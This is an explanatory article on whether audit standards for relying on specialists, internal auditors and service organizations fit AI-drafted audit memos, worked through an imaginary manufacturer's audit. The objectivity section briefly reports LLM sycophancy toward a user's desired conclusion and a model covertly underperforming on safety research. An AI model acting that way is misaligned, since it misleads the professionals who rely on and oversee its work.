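# Professional reliance standards and human oversight of AI-drafted work

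## What does a professional take on by signing an AI draft?

Professional reliance standards are the rules on when an auditor, lawyer, doctor or other professional may build on someone else's work, and what the professional must check first. Auditors have long had detailed standards, because no audit partner could count the stock, value the pension scheme and read every contract of a large company alone. Professionals now also sign work from large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text from statistical patterns in their training data. An AI-drafted deliverable is a document that an AI system wrote in whole or large part and that a professional issues under their own responsibility. Its signatory is the person who signs or approves it and answers for it. Such documents raise the questions of whether the older rules on reliance fit them and whether signatories find the errors in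 them.

### One memo and three people

In an imaginary audit of a mid-sized manufacturer, the audit team needs to know early on what the board discussed during the year, because a lawsuit or a dispute with a lender would change where the accounts are likely to be wrong. A first-year associate uploads twelve months of board minutes to the firm's AI tool, which returns a four-page memo on what seems relevant. The associate reads the memo, changes a few phrases and saves it to the audit file. A manager reviews it, asks one question about a bank loan and approves it. Some weeks later, the partner in charge signs the audit report. The partner has never opened the minutes, and perhaps nobody else has either.

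The task is realistic. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), uses summarizing board minutes as the first worked example in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), though the hypothetical firm in the example also requires the auditor to read the minutes.

Before the tool arrived, the associate would have written the memo and the manager would have been its first reviewer. Now the first reviewer is the associate, the least experienced person on the team. The associate and the manager each record a sign-off, a statement that a person has done or reviewed a piece of work, but the associate's is now ambiguous because it could mean "I prepared this" or only "I read this". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), summarizing the FRC's position, notes that staff who review AI output need enough competence to identify its deficiencies. A first-year associate may well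 lack that competence.

None of this changes who is accountable for the result. In its press notice for the guidance, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC states that "the human auditor is always accountable". It holds firms and Responsible Individuals, the UK term for the people a firm authorizes to sign audit reports, accountable for audit quality. A contract with the software vendor might share out the cost of a mistake, but it would not transfer that accountability.

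### What the signature asserts

The rules that govern the partner depend on where the company is and who invests in it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt, sometimes in a local version. Its sister board, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), writes the international code of ethics. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that perform them, while the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for most private-company audits. The FRC sets and enforces the British rules.

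The core of the assertion is much the same everywhere. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the current American statement of an auditor's general responsibilities, the auditor's objectives are to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and to issue a report that expresses an opinion. A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to affect the decisions of someone who uses the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not certainty. *AS 1001*, the older PCAOB standard that AS 1000 replaced, explains that the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud make absolute assurance impossible.

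By signing, the partner asserts that the team did enough work, with enough care, to support the opinion, but does not vouch for every sentence in the file. The Federal Register notice of AS 1000 (2024) lists due professional care, competence and professional judgement among the principles behind the work. These principles concern how people reached a conclusion as well as whether it was right.

In American audit inspections, the most serious findings concern audits in which the firm had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence to support its opinion when it issued its report, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026). Such a finding depends on what was in the file on that date, so it stands even if the company's accounts turn out to be correct. Likewise, if the audit required someone to check the memo against the minutes and nobody did, the file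 lacks evidence it needed, even if the tool got everything right.

Reasonable assurance also leaves room for some error in a tool's output. The FRC invokes it when discussing how many deficiencies a firm may tolerate, because an audit that isn't expected to be perfect doesn't need every part to be perfect. The limit is hard to set, and it depends on what else the team does to cover the same risk.

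### Reliance, evidence, scepticism and automation bias

Reliance means using another party's work or output without redoing all of it. The partner relies on the manager, and the manager relies on the associate. The new link is the associate's reliance on the tool in the imaginary case. Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the opinion. The minutes could plainly qualify, but it is much less clear whether the memo is itself evidence or only a guide to the minutes.

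Professional scepticism means having a questioning attitude and assessing evidence critically. Its opposite in work with machines is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily and discount information that contradicts it. This bias leads to errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is accepting something wrong in the output. For example, the memo reports that a lender waived a breach of its loan terms when the board had only discussed asking for a waiver, and the associate carries the waiver into the risk assessment. An error of omission is failing to notice something the tool missed. For example, the memo leaves out a customer's legal claim that appears in the October minutes, and nobody on the team learns of it.

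A reader can avoid an error of commission by doubting a sentence on the page. To avoid an error of omission, the reader has to notice that something is missing, and nothing in the memo prompts them to look for it, so reading the draft slowly and carefully does little on its own to prevent this kind of error.

Regulators have publicly raised this concern for some time. The law firm King & Spalding reports that in December 2025 the PCAOB's then acting chair warned that overreliance on AI may undermine auditors' scepticism and judgement. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) raised the same risk in an April 2026 report, according to Acts Online's summary, *IFIAR* (2026). In the PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech from late 2025, a board member cited research finding that university students who used LLMs for writing and research tasks put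 in less mental effort and reasoned less well than those who used traditional search. The finding is suggestive at most, because students differ from auditors and no partner reviews a classroom task.

Technology may also have the opposite effect. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) cites ISA 220 (Revised), the standard on managing quality in a single audit, under which technology may strengthen scepticism by letting auditors evaluate more data and challenge management more effectively. This is plausible too, since a tool that processes all twelve sets of minutes may bring up a remark that a tired associate would have skimmed past. Both effects have to be measured to find out which is stronger, because regulators' warnings cannot establish that.

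### How an AI draft differs from a junior's

An AI tool is like a junior auditor in that both produce drafts of uncertain quality that someone senior must review. Audit firms already know how to supervise juniors, but much of what makes their review of a junior's work effective is missing when the draft comes from an AI tool.

The most obvious difference between a junior's draft and an AI draft is the prose. A junior who does not understand a loan agreement tends to write a vague paragraph about it, and an experienced manager spots the vagueness. In the FRC's example, firms caution staff that the AI tool tends to "sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong", so a reviewer cannot treat polished prose as a sign that the content is correct.

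The sources of an AI draft are also harder to establish. A manager can ask a junior which page a statement came from and why it seemed important. Some tools cite the passages they draw on, which helps a lot, but the audit firm usually cannot obtain the LLM's training data to evaluate it. If the manager asks the tool to explain its draft, the answer is more generated text that also needs checking.

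Uneven skill is also harder to manage in an AI tool than in a junior. Managers learn that one junior is good on leases and weak on tax, and they check the tax work more closely. The FRC advises firms to test AI tools on diverse cases because the tools' opacity makes it hard to predict where they will perform less well. Performance can also change with the wording of an instruction or an update to the underlying model, so a good memo last month is weaker evidence about this month's memo than it would be if a person had written both.

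The FRC observes that AI procedures may cover an entire population of items where auditors would traditionally test a sample, though the insight into each item may be less conclusive. If a tool reads two thousand contracts in an afternoon, the manager has more output to review but no more time to review it.

Finally, the tool holds no licence and bears no liability. Many juniors are not yet licensed either, but a firm can discipline or dismiss them, and most want a career that a reputation for careless work would hurt. Nothing comparable restrains software, so the people involved bear all the consequences of its errors.

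### Five ways a draft goes wrong

The FRC sorts deficiencies in LLM output into five categories. The table applies them to the imaginary audit.

| Deficiency | What it is | Example in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Information that the LLM fabricated | The memo cites a March resolution to close a factory; the minutes contain no such resolution |
| Omission | The absence of information that belongs in the output | The tool shortens every part of the minutes by about the same amount, and a brief exchange about a legal claim disappears |
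| Distortion | Misrepresentation of meaning, emphasis or implications | The board feared a breach of its loan terms; the memo describes the loan as "under routine review" |
| Faulty reasoning | Unsupported or illogical arguments or conclusions | The tool rates each of the company's controls separately, adds up the ratings and declares the whole system strong, although several controls share one weak point |
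| Inconsistency | Information that conflicts with itself, or with earlier output without justification | The memo values the legal claim at £2 million on page one and £3 million on page three |

A reviewer who has only the memo could find the inconsistency and might find the faulty reasoning. Someone would find the other three errors only by comparing the memo with the minutes or by already knowing the company well. An omission is the hardest to find because there is no suspicious sentence to check.

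Faults in an AI draft sometimes come from what the user gave the tool. The FRC describes a case much like the one about controls and attributes the fault to the prompt, because the user never told the tool to look for shared weaknesses or interdependencies. In another FRC example, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, but some of its facts about the company are no longer true, so the output lacks important considerations. A signatory therefore takes responsibility for the team's inputs to the tool as well as its output.

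An audit can also suffer when the AI's output is correct. The FRC gives a hypothetical example of a tool that checks contracts for leases and correctly summarizes the relevant sections. The auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts, and so never looks for other obligations that the company might have to provide for in its accounts.

### How much work AI now drafts

In the July 2024 *Staff Update on Outreach Activities*, PCAOB staff found that the use of generative AI in audits and financial reporting was at an early stage. According to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, the staff found that this early use was concentrated in administrative and research tasks, such as drafting memos and summarizing accounting policies.

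AI use has since spread into the audit work itself. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) gathered the views of 243 people on six continents in the second half of 2025. Participants described firms building tools to detect anomalies, test transactions in detail and tie figures in the financial statements back to their sources. They expected a move to agentic AI, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision, and regarded human oversight of such systems as non-negotiable. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reported that by March 2026 PwC and Deloitte were adopting agentic AI for tasks such as analysing financial statements.

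IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals, 66% of whom said AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use in selected functions, or in pilot projects. That figure needs some care because it covers everything from daily use to a trial in one office, and because Caseware, which sells audit software, sponsored the poll.

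Companies under audit are also adopting AI. Active use across the finance function more than doubled in two years, according to KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026). KPMG's *Three out of four companies use AI in their finance departments* (2026) bases that figure on a survey of 1,013 executives in 20 countries and names planning, forecasting and analysis as the uses. The evidence on drafting is more anecdotal. The PCAOB board member cited a Wall Street Journal report of October 2025 that companies were using generative AI to help write management's discussion and analysis, the narrative part of an annual report, and that some planned to have AI produce the first draft of their financial statements as early as 2026. O'Bannon's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (2026) reports that by November 2026 AI had moved into the estimates and judgements that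 external auditors review.

All these percentages count companies or respondents, so they don't measure the share of documents that AI drafted. Many companies might struggle to tell an auditor what that share is. KPMG (2026) found that only 42% count as fully ready for assurance over their AI-enabled finance processes, and 29% track where their adoption of AI fails. The Center for Audit Quality, an American industry body, warns in *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) of "invisible AI" inside everyday accounting systems and of staff using tools outside approved channels. The same newsletter discusses boards that use AI to record and transcribe their meetings. In the imaginary audit, the associate's memo could therefore be an AI summary of minutes that AI also drafted.

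### Three existing models

Standard-setters have so far mostly extended existing rules to cover AI-drafted work. The IAASB is issuing four guides on AI tools, which it describes in *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* as support for applying its quality management standards, with no new requirements. It has published the introduction and first guide, and plans to publish the others in stages by August 2027. It has also proposed revisions to its audit evidence standards that address automated tools more broadly.

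A partner who has to sign this year must therefore reason from the rules for other kinds of outside work, and auditing offers three models. The tool might resemble a specialist, a person or firm with expertise outside accounting and auditing, such as the actuary who values a pension scheme. The vendor might resemble a service organization, an outside company such as a payroll provider that runs processes for a client and whose controls affect the client's records. Or the draft might be information that the auditor must test for relevance and reliability before using it as audit evidence.

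## When may an auditor rely on a specialist, and could an AI tool qualify?

When an actuary values a company's pension scheme, the audit partner usually could not have produced the figure and may not follow all the mathematics behind it. ISA 620, the international auditing standard on specialists (which it calls experts), still allows an auditor to accept an expert's conclusions as appropriate audit evidence if the auditor has followed the required steps and found the work adequate. If an AI tool could qualify as a specialist, a partner might accept its memo on the same terms.

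An auditor who uses an expert remains fully responsible for the audit opinion. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019) bars an auditor who gives a clean opinion from mentioning the expert in the audit report unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the auditor must state in the report that the mention does not reduce the auditor's responsibility.

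### The steps in ISA 620

The auditor first decides whether the audit needs an expert. Someone who has audited several insurers may know enough about insurance reserves to manage without one. The more complex the matter and the higher the risk of a material misstatement, the more likely the auditor is to need an expert.

The auditor must then evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence is the nature and level of the person's expertise. Capability is the ability to use that expertise in this engagement, which may depend on time and resources. Objectivity concerns how bias, a conflict of interest or other people's influence might affect the expert's judgement. The auditor can draw on experience of the expert's earlier work, the opinions of other auditors, licences, professional memberships and publications. A good general reputation is not enough. The FRC's text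 gives the example of an actuary who specializes in property and casualty insurance but has limited expertise in pensions.

The auditor also has to understand the field well enough to define the task and judge the result. The auditor and the expert agree on the scope and objectives of the work, who does what, how they will communicate and what form the report will take. They may need a more detailed written agreement if the subject is complex or the auditor has not used the expert before.

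When the expert delivers the work, the auditor judges whether the findings are relevant, reasonable and consistent with the other audit evidence. If the expert made significant assumptions, the auditor also evaluates those assumptions and the methods. If the work depends on source data, the auditor considers whether the data are relevant, complete and accurate. To check these things, the auditor may question the expert, read the expert's working papers, compare figures with published statistics or redo some calculations. If the work is inadequate, the auditor asks the expert for more or carries out other procedures. If the problem still isn't resolved, the auditor may have to modify the audit opinion.

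Until recently, ISA 620 only implied that an auditor must not use the work of an expert who fails the evaluation of competence and objectivity. The IAASB (2026) made this explicit in amendments for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. According to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), the board had first planned to address this only in explanatory material, but several respondents, including IFIAR, wanted more explicit requirements. One argument was that a firm rule would bring consistency even in countries that have not adopted the international ethics code.

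The ethics code is stricter in one respect. IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) bars an accountant from using an expert's work if the accountant cannot determine whether the expert is competent. IESBA's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) adds that safeguards can sometimes address a threat to an expert's objectivity but cannot make up for a lack of competence.

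### Three relationships in the American rules

The PCAOB sorts specialists by whom they work for. If an audit depends on the value of a factory, for example, the company may use its own valuer, or the audit firm may use one on its staff or hire one from outside.

The company's valuer helps to prepare the accounts, so the auditor tests the valuation. Under Appendix A of *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, the auditor assesses the valuer's knowledge, skill and ability, and considers whether the company can significantly affect the valuer's judgement, for example through employment or other financial ties. The auditor then tests the accuracy and completeness of the data the company supplied and evaluates the relevance and reliability of data from elsewhere. The significant assumptions must be reasonable and the methods appropriate.

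A valuer on the audit firm's staff belongs to the audit team, so the partner supervises the valuer's work. Under Appendix C of the PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, the partner or a senior member of the team explains the objectives and the relevant facts about the company, and agrees with the valuer on who will test the data, assumptions and methods. The partner or senior member later reviews the valuer's report and evaluates whether it provides sufficient appropriate evidence.

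The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers an outside valuer hired by the audit firm. The auditor briefs the valuer and reviews the work following the same pattern as for staff, but must also look into the valuer's ties to the company. To assess skill, the auditor considers the valuer's licence or accreditation, experience and standing in the field. The auditor cannot use a valuer with too little skill, but may use one with a compromising relationship if the auditor does additional work on the data, assumptions and methods. If the valuer's objectivity is low, the auditor applies the same procedures as for the company's own valuer.

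### Why the auditor need not redo the work

In the 2025 Spotlight publication *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists*, PCAOB inspection staff explain that an auditor does not have to reperform a company specialist's work (independently redo it to see whether the result is the same) or check that it complies with every technical rule of the specialist's field. They also observe that auditors typically lack a specialist's training and may not have complete access to the work. An auditor's own estimate of oil reserves would prove little about whether an engineer's estimate was right.

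The amount of evidence the auditor needs depends on four factors: the risk of material misstatement, the significance of the specialist's work to the auditor's conclusion, the specialist's skill, and the company's ability to influence the specialist. In one of the staff's examples, an oil company employs an experienced engineer to estimate its reserves. Much of the engineer's pay depends on the company's earnings, and the engineer reports to the chief financial officer. The risk is high and the estimate is significant, so the auditor needs more persuasive evidence and must examine the data, assumptions and methods more closely.

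In another example, a manufacturer hires an experienced actuary from a highly regarded firm that has no other relationship with the company. The risk is again high and the work again significant, but the auditor can give the work less attention than if the actuary were less skilled or more open to the company's influence. Knowledge of the actuary replaces some checks on the work, but the auditor still has to test the company's data and evaluate the actuary's assumptions and methods.

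Auditors could once rely on specialists much more heavily. The earlier version of AS 1210 dated from the early 1970s, when auditors used specialists mainly for pensions, insurance reserves and reserves of oil or minerals. A paragraph from it, preserved in the PCAOB's *AS 1210 ARM Amendment*, allowed an auditor to conclude that the evidence was sufficient if the specialist's findings supported the accounts. The PCAOB explained why it was replacing that version in *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2019), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, published for comment. Outside certain fair value measurements, the auditor had to understand the specialist's methods and assumptions but did not have to evaluate them. The old rules also did not distinguish between a specialist who helped the company prepare its accounts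 and one hired by the auditor to examine them.

Some larger firms went beyond these requirements and had their own specialists examine the company's valuations. Smaller firms typically asked the company's specialist about their qualifications and relationships, sometimes by questionnaire, but did not evaluate the specialist's methods. Inspectors found that some auditors had not tested the data, understood the methods or looked into the specialist's qualifications. According to the notice published by the SEC, inspectors later found fewer failures in how some firms used their own specialists, possibly because the firms had begun to involve them earlier and talk to them more often. They did not find a similar drop in failures involving companies' specialists. The PCAOB adopted its amendments in December 2018, for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020.

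Some auditors still accept a company specialist's report without evaluating it, even though stricter rules now require them to. The 2025 Spotlight by PCAOB inspection staff describes auditors who did nothing with the report except put it in the audit file. Some tested the financial data behind an estimate but ignored the geological data or the employee records. Others overlooked information in the company's annual filings that was inconsistent with the specialist's report. The staff give no counts, so their list cannot show how common these failures are. An associate who changes a few phrases in an AI memo and saves it to the file has done little more than the auditors who only filed the specialist's report.

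### An AI tool against the conditions

An AI tool does not meet the definition of a specialist, regardless of the quality of its work. Under the PCAOB's rules for outside specialists, a specialist is a person or firm, and ISA 620 refers to an individual or organization. The tool's vendor is an organization, but its expertise is in building software, and normally nobody there has examined the audit client. When the PCAOB amended its rules in 2018, it considered how technology might affect the use of specialists and judged the rules flexible enough for continued advances, but it did not suggest that a tool could be a specialist.

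The definition also excludes expertise in accounting and auditing. Under the FRC's text, someone who knows tax law is an expert for this purpose, but someone who knows how to account for deferred tax is not. The American rules also exclude income taxes and information technology, because the PCAOB treats them as specialized areas of accounting and auditing. Many AI drafts fall within the excluded areas, such as a memo on how to account for a lease or a summary of board minutes for the risk assessment. The auditor should already have the skill for this work, so the main reason for accepting a specialist's conclusion without redoing the work does not apply. Other drafts do fall within a specialist's field. ISA 620's examples of such fields include the interpretation of contracts and the valuation of complex financial instruments.

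A firm could still use the specialist rules as a guide, even though they do not formally apply. It would then have to find an equivalent for each condition.

An auditor can treat an actuary's qualification as evidence of general competence, because a person who can pass the examinations can usually handle ordinary actuarial work. An LLM's examination results are not evidence of this kind, since it may do well on a hard question and badly on an easier one that a user has phrased differently. A firm can therefore measure the tool's competence only task by task. For example, it could take 200 sets of minutes in which experienced auditors have marked every legal claim, give the tool unmarked copies, and count how many of the claims it finds. Such a test may be better evidence than a licence, because few audit firms ever see an actuary perform 200 tasks with known answers. But the result applies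 only to that task and that version of the tool, and it is weak evidence of how the tool would perform for a client whose minutes look different.

Firms may run such tests centrally as part of tool certification, their process for approving a tool for a defined use. The rules on specialists suggest a limit to how far a partner can rely on that certification. The PCAOB staff point out that even when a firm screens specialists centrally, the partner must still assess whether the specialist has the skill for the particular audit. By the same reasoning, a partner would need to know whether the tool's approved use covers the client and task at hand.

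**Objectivity.** An AI tool has no financial or family ties to the client, so it would pass the usual questions about relationships. Those questions are meant to reveal whether anything might bias the specialist's judgement, and an AI tool can be biased by the way a request is worded. LLMs tend to agree with the views a user expresses, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, so an auditor who asks for a memo supporting management's conclusion makes the tool more likely to reach that conclusion. The existing rules concentrate on pressure from the company under audit, but this pressure comes from the audit team, which may not notice that it is applying any.

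The vendor also has an interest in selling the tool, possibly to the company under audit as well. If the company's finance staff and the audit team use the same underlying model, both may make the same mistake, and the auditor could take their agreement for confirmation. Similarly, under ISA 620, when someone played a significant role in preparing the information under audit, it may be impossible to reduce the threat to that person's objectivity enough for the auditor to use them as an expert. A model's effort may also depend on the subject. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, though OpenAI was not testing audit work.

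IESBA's code requires an auditor to ask an external expert for written information about the expert's interests and relationships. The IESBA staff expect experts to take more care when they have to answer in writing. An AI tool's vendor could disclose its own business relationships, but a firm would have to experiment to learn how easily the tool agrees with its user. For instance, it could request the same memo twice, specifying opposite conclusions.

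Like an engagement letter, a prompt can set out the purpose, the documents to use and the form of the answer, but there is no second party who has accepted the task. A good valuer objects when the scope is too narrow or a crucial document is missing, whereas a tool may produce an answer from whatever it receives. Record-keeping is easy, though. The British version of ISA 620 requires the auditor to document any request for an expert's advice and the advice received, and a saved prompt and output would do this more completely than notes of a telephone call.

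**Evaluation of the work.** This condition applies best to AI tools because it concerns the work more than whoever did it. An auditor can trace a figure to its source or recompute a discount whether a person or a program produced it. The auditor should also read any disclaimers, because the PCAOB lists those that affect the use of a specialist's report among the situations that ordinarily call for additional procedures. AI tools commonly carry a notice that their output may contain mistakes.

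Reasons are harder to evaluate than figures. One factor in the IESBA code is whether the expert can explain the inputs, assumptions and methods. A valuer can say why they rejected a comparable property, and the auditor can look for that reason in the working papers. The reason an AI tool gives may have had nothing to do with how it produced the draft. The auditor can still check whether the reason is a good one, but it doesn't show what else the tool ignored.

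Under the IESBA code, accountants also consider whether an expert is in good standing with a professional body and whether a regulator has published disciplinary action against the expert. Both are evidence of the expert's past conduct, and an AI tool has no such record.

Most of the qualities an AI tool lacks are the ones that allow an auditor to do less checking of a human specialist's work. An auditor who evaluated only the data, assumptions, methods and findings of an AI draft would be following half of the specialist rules. Without the other half, which concerns the person, the auditor would have little justification for not redoing some of the work.

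### Internal auditors and supervised staff as alternatives

Auditing standards already cover the use of audit work done by people who are not fully independent. Many large companies employ internal auditors, who test controls and records for management and the board. The external auditor may use some of their work under ISA 610, the international standard, or AS 2605, its American counterpart.

ISA 610 requires the external auditor to evaluate the internal auditors' competence, the organizational arrangements that support their objectivity, and whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way. The external auditor makes all the significant judgements in the audit, and uses less of the internal auditors' work where the work calls for more judgement or the risk is higher. The external auditor must also reperform some of the work. If internal auditors examined 60 invoices, for example,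 the external auditor might repeat the checks on ten of them. AS 2605 also requires the external auditor to test some of the work, on either the same items the internal auditors examined or similar ones.

For AI drafts on accounting and auditing matters, this model fits better than the specialist model. The external auditor has the skill to redo the work and can do so without needing explanations from the tool. Redoing the work can also reveal omissions, for example if an auditor reads three sets of minutes before looking at the AI summaries of them. The restriction on judgement-heavy work is also sensible when it is hard to establish why a tool produced its output.

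Reperformance is an imperfect way to check an AI tool. If an auditor reperforms the work on ten of sixty invoices and finds it correct, that supports relying on the other fifty only if all sixty were handled in much the same way. Internal auditors who follow a common programme may come close to that, but a tool might handle nine ordinary contracts well and then fail on one with an unusual layout. The auditor would need to consider such differences when choosing items to reperform. Reperforming a summary also means reading the source, so the tool saves no reading time on that document.

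The IESBA provisions do not apply to people whom an accountant engages and who work under the accountant's direction, supervision and review, such as some subcontractors. The IESBA staff describe that supervision as telling subcontractors their responsibilities, tracking their progress and reviewing whether the work supports the conclusions. When an auditor writes the prompt, reads the draft and corrects it, this looks more like supervising a subcontractor than hiring an independent actuary. On that view, the rules for supervising staff would be the place to start. But those rules also assume a worker who can accept responsibility and raise concerns. The PCAOB's supervision standard, for example, requires team members to bring significant accounting and auditing issues to their supervisors' attention.

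Some of IESBA's warnings about using experts apply almost unchanged to AI tools, because they concern the accountant rather than the expert. In the section of its code for accountants who work in companies, IESBA lists circumstances that may threaten the accountant's compliance when using an expert. The accountant may lack the expertise to understand and explain the findings, lack the time to evaluate them, or feel pressure to defer to the expert's perceived authority. A manager who must approve dozens of fluent AI-drafted memos on a short deadline could easily face all three.

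Where a draft does fall in a specialist's field, the auditor may be unable to reperform the work, as with an actuary's work. An auditor who could not value a complex derivative without the tool cannot tell whether the tool valued it correctly. The sensible course is to have a human specialist evaluate the draft. The firm would then apply the specialist rules to that person, who can meet the conditions in those rules.

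### An impairment model and an impairment memo

Suppose that the manufacturer in the imaginary audit has a division whose assets appear in its accounts at £40 million. The company must write the assets down, which accountants call an impairment, if it cannot expect to recover that amount by using or selling them. Assume that selling would bring in less than continued use, so the answer depends on future cash flows. If next year's cash flow is C, grows at a constant rate g and continues indefinitely, and r is the discount rate that converts future money into today's, the division is worth:

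C ÷ (r − g)

Management expects £4 million next year and growth of 2%, and uses a discount rate of 11%. The division is then worth £4 million ÷ 0.09, or £44.4 million, and the company needs no write-down. At a discount rate of 12% the division is worth £40 million, and at 13% it is worth £36.4 million and the company needs a write-down of £3.6 million.

In one version of the audit, the firm hires an outside valuation specialist to build an independent model. In the other, an associate uploads management's forecast to an AI tool and asks it for a memo supporting the conclusion that no impairment is needed.

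| Condition | Specialist's model | AI-drafted memo |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Valuation, which is outside accounting | Partly valuation, but the conclusion about the write-down is accounting |
| Competence | A professional qualification and a record of valuing similar businesses | The firm's test results for impairment memos, if it has any |
| Objectivity | Written answers about ties to the manufacturer | No personal ties, but the request gave away the desired answer |
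| Agreed task | A letter making the specialist responsible for the discount rate and the auditor for testing the forecast | A prompt that makes nobody responsible for checking the discount rate |
| Data | The auditor compares the forecast with the approved budget | The auditor does the same and checks that the tool copied the figures correctly |
| Assumptions | A rate of 12%, which the specialist derived from comparable companies | Management's own 11%, with the comment that it is in line with the industry |
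| Method | A model with visible formulas | The same formula, which anyone on the team can recompute |
| Findings | No margin above £40 million | A margin of £4.4 million |

The arithmetic in the AI memo is correct, so a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would approve the memo. Its weakness is the discount rate. The auditor needs evidence about whether management's 11% is reasonable, but the memo repeats that figure with an unsupported comment. The specialist's 12% might also be wrong, but the specialist chose it independently and can show the auditor the companies it is based on.

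Both versions would fail unless the auditor compared them with other evidence. The September board minutes record that a large customer is leaving, which will cut next year's cash flow by 15%, to £3.4 million. At the specialist's rate, the division is then worth £34 million, requiring a £6 million write-down. Even at management's rate, it is worth only £37.8 million, £2.2 million less than the figure in the accounts. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor should tell an outside specialist about matters that could affect the work, and a specialist who hadn't been told about the departure might well ask about major customers. The tool had only the forecast, and the associate had not thought to include the minutes.

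If the firm treated the memo as it treats internal auditors' work, a manager who had not read the memo would calculate the division's value from the approved budget and the minutes, then compare the result with the memo's. The manager could find the missing customer this way. The discount rate would still require valuation expertise, so the team might have to hire the specialist, and the tool would then have saved little more than the time needed to write the memo.

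## Can assurance from an AI vendor replace a firm's own checks?

An AI tool has none of the personal qualities that let an auditor trust a specialist. But its vendor can hire an independent auditor to examine how it runs the tool, then give every customer the report. Payroll companies and other outside processors have long done this, and the American standard on such reports took effect in 1993.

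### The payroll processor

Suppose the manufacturer in the imaginary audit sends its employees' hours and pay rates to a payroll company each month and gets back payslips, tax figures and a total for its accounts. Wages are one of the manufacturer's largest costs, so the audit team needs evidence that the total is right, but the calculation happens on the payroll company's computers. A payroll company with 3,000 customers could not host a separate audit team for each one every year, and most of the teams would repeat the same tests. So it hires one auditor, called a service auditor, to test its controls and write a report that all the customers' auditors can use. Controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to the pay software.

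ISA 402 is the international standard on how a customer's auditor may use a service auditor's report on a provider's controls. The PCAOB's *AS 2601* is the American counterpart for public companies. The service auditor writes the report under ISAE 3402, the international standard for that work, or a national equivalent. Americans call it a SOC 1 (System and Organization Controls) report. A SOC 2 report covers the security of a provider's systems and, if the provider chooses, their availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2022), auditors of financial statements use SOC 1 reports, and customers use both kinds. AI vendors commonly offer SOC 2 reports, which deal more with the safety of customers' data than with the accuracy of their accounts.

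The audit team does not always need a report. The HKICPA's *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization* (2022), Hong Kong's version of ISA 402, describes checks that a company can run on its payroll provider, such as comparing the data it sent with the data that came back and recomputing a sample of the payslips. If the manufacturer's staff do this well, the audit team can test their work and rely on it, whatever controls the payroll company has. The team can also test controls at the payroll company. If it still cannot get enough evidence, it should qualify the audit opinion or decline to give one.

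The partner remains fully responsible, as with a specialist's work. AS 2601 bars the partner from citing the report as part of the basis for the audit opinion, because the service auditor has not examined any of the manufacturer's accounts.

These rules apply directly to some AI vendors. If the manufacturer uses an AI tool to read supplier invoices and draft the accounting entries, the tool is part of the company's information system for financial reporting, so its vendor is a service organization. If the audit firm uses a tool to draft its own memo on the board minutes, the vendor is not a service organization, because the tool plays no part in producing the manufacturer's accounts. The firm's duties come from ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on quality management in audit firms, and the firm itself has to approve the tool. The firm can still ask the vendor for a service auditor's report and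 read it in much the same way.

### How to read a report on an AI vendor

A Type 1 report describes the provider's controls and gives the service auditor's opinion on whether they were suitably designed on a particular date. It contains no evidence that anyone followed them. For a Type 2 report, the service auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, ordinarily at least six months. For example, an AI vendor's Type 1 report might show that on 30 June the vendor had a sensible procedure for approving new versions of its model, but a customer would need a Type 2 report to learn whether staff followed it.

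The provider's management chooses which applications and control objectives the tests cover. The service auditor has to be satisfied that the objectives are reasonable and fit the provider's contracts, but gives no opinion on anything beyond those objectives. An AI vendor is likely to promise security and reliable access in its contract, but not correct answers, so the report may not cover accuracy. Coverage can also differ between products. In one of the sample reports in AS 2601, the provider required passwords for two of its applications but not for two others. Customers would therefore need to check that the report covers the product and model they use.

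A Type 2 report also lists the tests and their results. Under the PCAOB's *AI 18* (here "AI" stands for auditing interpretation), the list should give the sample size and the number and nature of any relevant exceptions, meaning cases in which a control failed, even if the provider met the objective overall. Suppose a service auditor examines 25 model updates and finds two that nobody approved. The opinion might still be favourable, but an auditor whose client used the tool just after one of those updates would want to know what that update changed.

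Providers also assume that customers will run some controls themselves. A payroll company cannot tell whether a manager has added a fictitious employee, so it expects the customer to approve the staff list. The service auditor's opinion is conditional on customers doing this. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 402* (2018), an auditor who relies on a Type 2 report must find out whether the client has put the relevant controls in place and test whether they work. An AI vendor might expect its customers to close the accounts of staff who leave, upload complete documents and have a competent person review each draft. If the vendor's controls depend on that review, a favourable report is no reason for the firm to review less.

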